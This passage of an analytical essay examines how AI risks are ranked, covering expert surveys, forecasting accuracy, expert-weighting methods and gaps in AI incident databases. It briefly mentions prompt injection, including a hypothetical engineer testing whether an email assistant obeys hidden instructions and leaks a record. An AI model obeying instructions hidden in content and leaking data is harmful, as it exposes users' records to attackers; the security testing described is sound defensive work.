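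There are good reasons to expect a strong correlation. Some categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Other categories are causes of harm rather than separate harms. One panelist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another revised their ratings for competitive dynamics after deciding that competition could lead to severe harms in other categories. A single disaster could therefore count under four or five categories.

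The researchers give the same warning in a footnote. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, they consider the outcomes likely to be correlated, and they say that readers should not infer a high overall probability from the 18 separate ones. They are right, but this limits how readers can use the numbers. Adding up the probabilities to get the total risk from AI, or adding up the benefits of reducing each risk, would count some disasters several times. A question about the chance of any catastrophe at all would have helped a lot.

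### What counts as a catastrophe

Even 85% would not be absurd if the threshold for a catastrophe were low enough, and for financial loss it may be. The researchers first set that threshold at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after six experts tried out the survey while thinking aloud, because estimates already put the current damage from some risks above $10 billion a year. Under the old threshold, an expert who counted financial losses could have called those risks catastrophic almost automatically.

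The new threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, and one panelist wrote that AI financial scams already cost more than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year of work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if the future was going well overall. The change also left a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5, and a panelist asked which to choose. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap but decided that a sixth level would take the experts more effort without making their answers much more precise.

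An expert's estimate therefore depends on which kind of harm they have in mind. Someone thinking about money might consider a catastrophe from fraud almost certain, while someone thinking about a million deaths might consider it almost impossible. The average of their answers doesn't estimate the probability of either event. News coverage can lose this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with one-in-five odds that AI will either become dangerously capable with weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions", although the definition it gives later also includes a $100 billion loss with no deaths.

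The levels may not match across kinds of harm either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares a level with one million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million. They say they used the best scale they could find, and that agreeing on a better one would take a separate Delphi study. The problem was worst for AI welfare, meaning the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer. The scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column for human rights. Many found this difficult, and the researchers warn against reading the low ratings as a judgment that the issue is unimportant.

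Another objection is that the estimates may include harm that would have happened without AI. In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), the forum post that announced the results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks but merely become associated with them as it spread into everything. A panelist had asked a similar question about a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who may then die waiting for a transplant. The panelist wanted to know whether an expert should count all those deaths or only those beyond what would have happened with the most likely alternative.

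Grilo's objection is strong for fraud and cyberattacks, which did a great deal of harm before AI and would continue without it, but much weaker for misaligned AI, a risk that can't exist without AI. A ranking that counts all harm involving AI will therefore tend to favour old problems that now involve AI. To decide where safeguards for AI would do most good, a company or government needs to know how much extra harm AI causes, which the severity scale did not measure separately.

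These problems make it risky to treat 10% as the limit of acceptable risk. On the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team writes that most established risk management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". But the paper describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warns that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. It also says that the figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The panelists specialise in AI risk and are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions.

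### Would other respondents give a different order?

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This makes it a little less likely that the Delphi panel was alarmed only because it attracted unusually worried people, although the same kind of people may have answered both surveys. However, a question about slowing down doesn't rank risks, and the self-improving systems in the article's title are hard to find in the Delphi ranking because AI that develops AI is one of eight abilities listed under dangerous capabilities.

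The vote behind the OWASP list does produce a ranking, and it differs considerably from the Delphi panel's. OWASP's security practitioners put prompt injection first and did not rank misinformation highly. The Delphi panel ranked false information fifth by severity and placed security vulnerabilities in AI systems, the category that best fits prompt injection, outside its top five for both severity and concern.

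The makeup of the panel may partly explain this, since people who defend software see different problems from people who study society. But 103 of the 272 Delphi experts claimed expertise in AI security. One of them gave as a top concern that AI systems process instructions in the same way whether they come from an administrator or a user. Attackers exploit much the same weakness in prompt injection.

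The questions also differed, since OWASP ranks threats to an application, while the Delphi researchers asked about harm to the world over five years. A panelist who rated false information as very severe cited the harm misinformation did during the COVID-19 pandemic and its effects on international trade. A practitioner securing a customer-service chatbot has little reason to consider either. The same person could put prompt injection first on one list and false information well above it on the other without contradicting themselves. To measure how much the choice of respondents affects the rankings, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question, with the same definition of harm.

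## How accurate is expert judgment when it can be checked?

The Delphi panel's estimates run to 2030, so nobody can score them yet. Researchers have scored many other expert judgments, though, including some forecasts about AI. Experts have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but have also overestimated some of its practical effects.

### When intuition is reliable

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when professionals' intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied people whose intuition works well, such as fire commanders. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition.

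For expert judgment to be accurate, the environment must be regular enough to offer cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell which babies were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. Researchers who interviewed them found that some of their cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. People who pick stocks have no such cues to learn, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

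Without these conditions, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Skill in one task may not extend to another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. For example, auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

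### Three AI risks

A security engineer might test whether a company's email assistant obeys instructions hidden in messages. She sends a test message and sees within a minute whether the assistant has leaked a record. After several hundred attempts, she probably has a good sense of which attacks work, at least until the company switches to a new model.

She is skilled at judging whether an attack works. To put prompt injection first on a list of risks, she would also need to know how often criminals try it, how much damage they do and how that compares with other failures. Her tests give her no feedback on any of this, and any feedback she did get could mislead her. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease and made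 his hunches come true. A security team that searches every incident for signs of injection will find more of it than a team that doesn't, and will feel that its priorities were right.

Feedback on overreliance is much slower. Suppose a hospital's doctors let an AI system read their scans and gradually lose the skill. The loss might show only years later, when the system fails, and by then the staff, patients and software will all have changed. An expert who predicted the problem would have trouble telling whether AI had caused it. Researchers could learn more by testing doctors' unaided skills every year than by asking experienced people for their impressions.

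Experts get no feedback on their forecasts of catastrophes, and even ordinary long-range forecasts take decades to score. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts that political experts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear status, which could not all be resolved until 2022. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is close to impossible, but *Long range subjective probability* argues that reviewers often exaggerated how badly those experts had done on shorter-range questions.

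Kahneman and Klein, however, are writing about intuition, whereas a Delphi panelist can reason slowly, look up base rates and read other people's objections. When the two conditions fail, a panelist's experience alone gives little reason to trust an estimate, but the estimate may still rest on a good argument.

### Scoring experts with Cooke's Classical Model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model to test experts instead of trusting their credentials. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Colson and Cooke (2017) describe how it works in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*.

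An analyst writes two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones that matter, which existing data can't answer. The seed questions, often about ten, come from the same field and have answers that the experts don't know but the analyst can find out. For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

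In a simplified, invented example, Ana and Ben answer ten seed questions. Each question is about the percentage of tests in which a particular AI assistant obeyed a hidden instruction. Ana always answers 20%, 50% and 80%, and Ben always answers 40%, 50% and 60%. Two of the ten true values fall outside Ana's range, and six fall outside Ben's.

The calibration score starts from the mismatch between the share of true values in each interval (s) and the share that should be there (p), added up over the four intervals:

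D = sum of s × ln(s/p)

One true value falls in each of Ana's outer intervals and four fall in each inner one, so D = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044. Her score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst finds it by multiplying D by twice the number of questions and looking up the result in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Ana's score is 0.83 and Ben's is 0.002.

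An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It compares p with the share of the whole scale that each interval covers (r):

I = sum of p × ln(p/r)

Ana's intervals cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the scale, which gives her an information score of 0.23. Ben's cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, which gives him 1.15. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores.

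| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Weight | 99% | 1% |

The full method also drops experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, so Ben would probably get no weight. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the target questions. If Ana's answers imply a 30% chance that attackers will steal more than 1,000 customer records next year, and Ben's imply 2%, equal weights give 16%, while performance weights give about 30%.

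That result is sensitive to small changes in the true values. Suppose three of them had been somewhat closer to 50%, so that only three of the ten fell outside Ben's range (two below it and one above). Ana's scores would stay the same, but Ben's calibration score would rise to 0.31, because three misses in ten could be bad luck. His narrower ranges would then give him 66% of the weight, and the estimate would fall to about 12%.

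### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies that used the model. Only 133 of the 516 experts in these studies had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold for a statistical test. Most studies had at least one such expert, but a panel's organisers could hardly have known in advance who that would be.

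Researchers rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so they test the weights on seed questions. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, score the result on the other 20%, and repeat this for other splits. With ten seed questions there are 45 possible splits, each tested on only two questions. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. In the larger collection, performance weights scored higher in 42 of 49.

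Performance weights did better than equal weights because they gave narrower ranges, even though their average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower (0.43, compared with 0.54). An engineer who needs a usable estimate may accept worse calibration for a narrower range. Someone worried about rare disasters has more reason to prefer equal weights, since a range that is too narrow can leave those disasters out.

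Robert Clemen, who first asked how the weights would do on new questions, found that they did better in 9 of 14 older studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended his approach to 40 older studies and found that the weights did worse on questions that had not been used to set them. Colson and Cooke reply that the older studies varied greatly in design and that the later ones are better run.

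The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the split. Cooke and colleagues concede that their tests support the general method but not any particular set of weights.

To better test whether differences between experts are just luck, they shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, about 2 or 3 of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score higher than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. So some experts are better than others, at least on questions of the same kind.

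It is harder to test whether the seed questions resemble the target questions. An analyst ranking AI risks could write good seed questions about how often hidden instructions work, but nobody can write one about an AI catastrophe, and an expert who knows the success rates of attacks may have no special knowledge of the collapse of governments. An easier improvement needs no seed questions. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' full probability distributions, then taking the median, gave errors 29% smaller than averaging the experts' medians.

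### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to connect checkable forecasts with views about catastrophe is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other.

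According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Structured debate barely reduced this eightfold difference.

Nobody can check those numbers now, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

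| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Rapid progress in language models drove all four of these, so they were not independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four. Still, both groups erred in the same direction, and the superforecasters erred by more.

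On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

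Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat predicting no change or a continuation of current trends. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such predictions. The group's median was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

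Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so giving more weight to the accurate participants would hardly have changed the tournament's extinction estimates. The superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities, which is some reason to think they underestimated its dangers too and that their 0.38% is too low. But this inference assumes that the disagreement is mainly about how capable AI will become. Two people can expect equally capable systems and still disagree about whether those systems would kill everyone.

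### Biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about whether language models could help people cause an epidemic. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

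Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk five times their baseline.

A later experiment exposed the opposite error. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with forecasts that 77 people had made beforehand:

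| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Fractionated expertise is a plausible explanation, because a virologist knows how to grow cells but has probably rarely watched an untrained person try to do it with minimal instructions.

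The 77 forecasters also put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, about the same as the baseline in the earlier study, even though o3 had matched the virologists by then. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, but it suggests that the first group may have overstated how much a test score would change their forecasts. After learning the results of the experiment, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

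### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

The institute now runs a panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. In its first results, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054, some 28 years after OpenAI published its solution.

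The panel's spring 2026 survey asked what length of software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

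A separate survey of 421 people did better on test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
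| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These respondents were unusual among experts, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even they underestimated revenue by almost half, and they expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

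Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* described an extremely rapid takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress on its numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to roughly 75% when more data came in. Todd finds that AI company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, but that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

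Over nine months, the superforecasters on the standing panel raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts about AI progress, so an organiser can't correct a panel's bias by learning once which kind of forecaster is too cautious.

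### From wrong dates to wrong rankings

Many rankings cover harm before a deadline, and an expert who expects every AI capability five years too late can get such a ranking wrong even if she has the capabilities in the right order. In an invented example, an expert gives fraud a 15% chance of causing a disaster by 2030. She gives a more advanced kind of attack a 20% chance of becoming possible by then, and a 50% chance of causing a disaster if it does, for a total of 10%. If the chance of it becoming possible is really 60%, the total is 30% and the advanced attack should rank first. The Delphi study also asked about harm by 2030, so if its panelists expected progress to be too slow, they probably ranked risks from future capabilities too low relative to existing risks.

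A ranking can also be wrong when experts' errors differ between risks. In the biology studies, experts expected AI to reach a test score later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in practice. A ranking based on expected test scores would contain a different error from one based on expected laboratory success, and correcting both by the same number of years would not help.

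There is very little direct evidence on how accurately experts rank outcomes. Epoch AI's survey included percentage scores for four tests, which form six pairs, and the forecasters put five of those pairs in the right order. They did not predict that Cybench would finish slightly ahead of SWE-Bench Verified. But their order was the same as the order at the start of the year, so copying that order would have been equally accurate.

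The survey also asked forecasters how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk rating during 2025 in each of four areas it tracked. They gave a 65% chance for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity, 40% for persuasion, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and raised the other three ratings, so the result doesn't show whether forecasters ranked those three correctly. The ratings also reflect OpenAI's judgment of its models' abilities rather than the amount of harm they caused.

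A better test would ask experts for the probabilities of, say, 30 specific AI failures over the next year, chosen so that some will happen and some won't. Researchers could then take every pair in which only one failure happened and count how often the experts gave the failure that happened the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers would have to look equally hard for all 30 failures, because otherwise the experts would get credit for predicting which failures reach the news.

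## Which AI incidents get recorded, and which go missing?

People look harder for some kinds of AI failure than for others. A robotaxi crash usually has witnesses, but a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine may never become known outside the conversation. An incident count therefore depends on both how often failures happen and how people find out about them.

### From event to record

Suppose a shop's AI assistant wrongly tells customers that they can't return faulty goods. For this to be included in a public count of AI incidents, a customer has to notice that the answer was wrong and realise that an AI system gave it. A journalist has to hear about it and decide to report it. Someone then has to submit the story to a database, and an editor has to accept it as an AI incident. The editor or a program also has to match it with other articles about the same event, so that it is counted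 only once, and assign it a category and perhaps a severity.

The reporting probability is the chance that an incident that occurred ends up in the database. It links what happens to what the database shows:

expected records = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Wrong advice from chatbots | Delivery robot crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10,000,000 answers | 100,000 trips |
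| Incident rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Events | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that someone notices | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that they then attribute it to AI | 40% | 80% |
| Chance that a news outlet then reports it | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that a database then adds it | 50% | 70% |
| Reporting probability | 2% | About 50% |
| Expected records | 20 | About 50 |

Wrong advice is ten times as common as robot crashes but has fewer than half as many records, because a crash is 25 times as likely to be reported. A low reporting probability distorts the ranking much less if it is the same for every risk. A database that captured 2% of each type of incident would have small counts, but they would be in roughly the right order.

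The equation leaves out false records, such as events in which AI played no part. One entry in the AI Incident Database is about an Amazon van that got stuck on tidal mudflats after following a GPS route. This counts as an AI failure only if AI is defined broadly. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that saying AI caused a harm means claiming the harm would not have happened without it, and often nobody can find out whether that is true.

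### How much goes missing in medicine

There is no complete list of AI incidents to compare the databases with. Medical researchers, by contrast, can estimate how many drug reactions go unreported by monitoring patients and checking how many of their reactions doctors reported. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir, which *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises, collected 43 such estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported.

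For a ranking, the spread of the estimates matters more than their median. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98% unreported, so only 2% to 18% of reactions were reported. Two equally common reactions at the ends of that range would differ ninefold in the number of reports. Some of the spread probably comes from differences between the studies' methods, but the remaining variation could still distort a ranking considerably.

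Doctors also fail to report many serious reactions. Hazell and Shakir found that the median under-reporting rate was still 85% for specific serious reactions to particular drugs. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, only 4% of 674 Canadian episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. But staff at one Australian centre submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Differences between the raw reports from the two would mostly reflect reporting habits.

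Much harm goes unreported even in hospitals, which have trained staff, patient charts and forms for reporting it. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, estimated that these systems captured 14% of the harm suffered by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. According to *Most hospital errors unreported, HHS says*, staff did not think another 61% of the events were the kind they should report, which leaves about 25% that they would usually have reported but didn't. The missing events included some deaths, according to RAPS's *86% of Adverse Patient Events Go Unreported in Hospitals* (2012).

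If most nurses and doctors don't recognise a reportable event, most chatbot users probably don't either. The hospital figure of 14% can't be applied directly to AI, though. A fatal robotaxi crash in a large city is very likely to make the news, while bad advice from a chatbot could be reported far less than 14% of the time.

Reports on medical devices that use AI miss some events and leave out details of others. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports of problems with such devices in a database run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Important fields were often blank or contained "No information". *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that the same database can't be used to estimate how common any type of event is, because events may be under-reported. The database can still show what kinds of problem occur.

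### What journalists and editors pick up

Public AI incident databases depend mainly on news reports. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and 4,743 linked news reports, almost all of them in English. They warn that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, that coverage may reflect harm to some groups more than others, and that people rarely report harms they don't yet have words for.

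A few people also have a large influence on the database. Most submitters have sent a single report, while a handful, mostly current or former editors, have sent hundreds. One of these frequent submitters told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. The researchers suspect that the focus on policing partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors.

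Scams may have been the largest category of new entries in early 2026 because of where one editor was searching. Atherton's roundup for February to April lists 109 new entries, including 22 scams and 16 political influence operations, the next largest category. During that period he was searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. Nine of the 22 scams took place in Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria, and several dated from 2023 or 2024.

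Without those nine, scams would have had 13 entries and political operations would have come first with 15, even excluding a Bulgarian network of fake Facebook profiles. The comparison is rough because the same search may have found other political cases. The scams had happened whether or not he looked for them, and a similar search in Indonesian or Swahili might well change the order again.

### What companies keep to themselves

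Some failures are visible only to the company running the system. If an AI agent exposes customer files and an engineer fixes the problem that afternoon, journalists are unlikely to hear about it.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that legal liability discourages companies from recording such events. He founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would share their own records, but says this has not happened in the way he wanted. A person has to show harm to win damages, and a company's detailed account of the harm its product did may become evidence in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes as incident records without describing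 anything as a harm.

Evidence from other industries supports him. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. People and companies often said that fear of liability was one reason they didn't report incidents, and some firms may deliberately keep fewer records. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. These are stated intentions, so the real effect could be smaller.

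Companies also say little after an incident becomes public. The AI Incident Database's editors began tagging official responses from developers and operators in 2023. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many were reactions from victims, lawmakers or other people. The few official statements promised improvement but did not explain what the company had learned.

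This silence probably affects some categories much more than others. After a deepfake scam, the victim and the impersonated celebrity may both talk to the press, and neither has much reason to protect the developer. When a company's own agent fails internally, everyone who knows may work for the company. Public databases therefore probably overrepresent misuse by outsiders relative to internal failures. Large companies appeared in 35% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, but many of those cases involved products whose failures users could see.

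### One incident or thousands?

Even when an event is well known, editors have to decide how many incidents to record. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AI Incident Database, discuss a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database has one entry for the scandal, but an editor could reasonably have created one for each family. The scandal is also hard to date because nobody knows exactly when the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued for families whose children had gone into foster care.

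Generative AI makes it much harder to decide what counts as one incident. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) includes an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025, or about 160,000 a day. Counting the whole episode as one incident gives it the same weight as a delivery robot stuck on a railway line, but if each image were counted separately, a single day's images would outnumber everything else in the AI Incident Database many times over.

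The database's editors have proposed grouping "variants", which are incidents with the same AI system, the same cause and similar harm. Grouping avoids thousands of near-identical entries, but readers can then no longer tell from the number of entries how many people were harmed. An editor would have to record the number of people separately, and often nobody knows it.

Gradual harms may never produce an event to count. One entry concerns reports that YouTube's recommendations showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to identify a single viewer who was harmed, but the effect on an electorate could matter a great deal. Simon Mylius, who works on MIT's incident tracker, told Booth that privacy problems and misinformation can seem minor case by case but add up to significant harm. The incident rate in the count equation is not well defined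 for such harms, because there is no clear unit of failure. Repeated surveys or measurements of the affected population would be more informative than a longer list of incidents.

Programs that merge news stories can miscount events and leave out corrections. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that its system collects articles about an event for four days. The system is likely to treat later articles as a separate event, so a scam that leads to an arrest in March and a trial in October could count more than once. It bases each entry's summary and labels on three articles available when it adds the event, so later corrections may not reach the entry.

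### Growing use and shifting attention

Reports to the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, and by October 2025, that year's total had already passed 2024's. Atherton told him that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Growing use of AI must also have contributed. If use tripled while the incident rate per use halved and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, reports would still rise by 50% (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), even though each use had become safer.

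Journalists' attention can also move from one kind of failure to another. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that reports about robots declined sharply after 2018, while reports about self-driving cars kept growing. It interpreted this as a shift in what journalists covered. The data also dip in 2022 because the database took in fewer reports that year, not because of a change in safety or journalism.

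OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some received a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others attention that came and went. A theme's share can fall even while its incidents become more common. If reports of privacy failures rose from 100 to 120 while all reports rose from 500 to 1,000, the share for privacy would drop from 20% to 12%.

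The same caution applies to apparent improvements. Booth reports that incidents of AI discrimination decreased in 2025. This could be because fewer systems discriminated or because fewer people investigated, since discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions, such as which job applicants a program rejects.

### Experts read the news too

When the same risk ranks first among experts and in an incident database, news coverage may have influenced both rankings, so one doesn't necessarily confirm the other.

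In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people in the United States how often each of 41 causes of death occurred. People tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as asthma and diabetes. They judged that accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many.

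In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, Combs and Slovic (1979) found that two American newspapers published over three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about deaths from disease. The newspapers and the public had similar biases, so checking people's estimates against a count of articles would have made the estimates look more accurate than they were. The studies don't prove that newspapers misled their readers, since journalists and readers may find the same deaths interesting. Either way, a match between the estimates and the article counts would not have been independent evidence that the estimates were accurate.

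AI incident data can also influence the expert opinions that seem to confirm it. The AI Incident Database collects news about deepfake scams, and Atherton emphasised in one roundup how common they had become. In February 2026 the *Guardian* used that analysis in an article about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. If a risk expert read the article and then ranked fraud first in a survey, the ranking would seem to confirm the database even though it was partly based on it.

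Lichtenstein's participants were members of the public, and specialists may depend less on the news. For example, a security engineer might rank prompt injection highly because of attacks in her company's logs rather than news reports. Survey organisers could ask respondents whether they based each rating mainly on their own work, on research or on news coverage. Agreement between the ratings and an incident database would mean more if it held among respondents who relied on their own work.

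### Coding is also expert judgment

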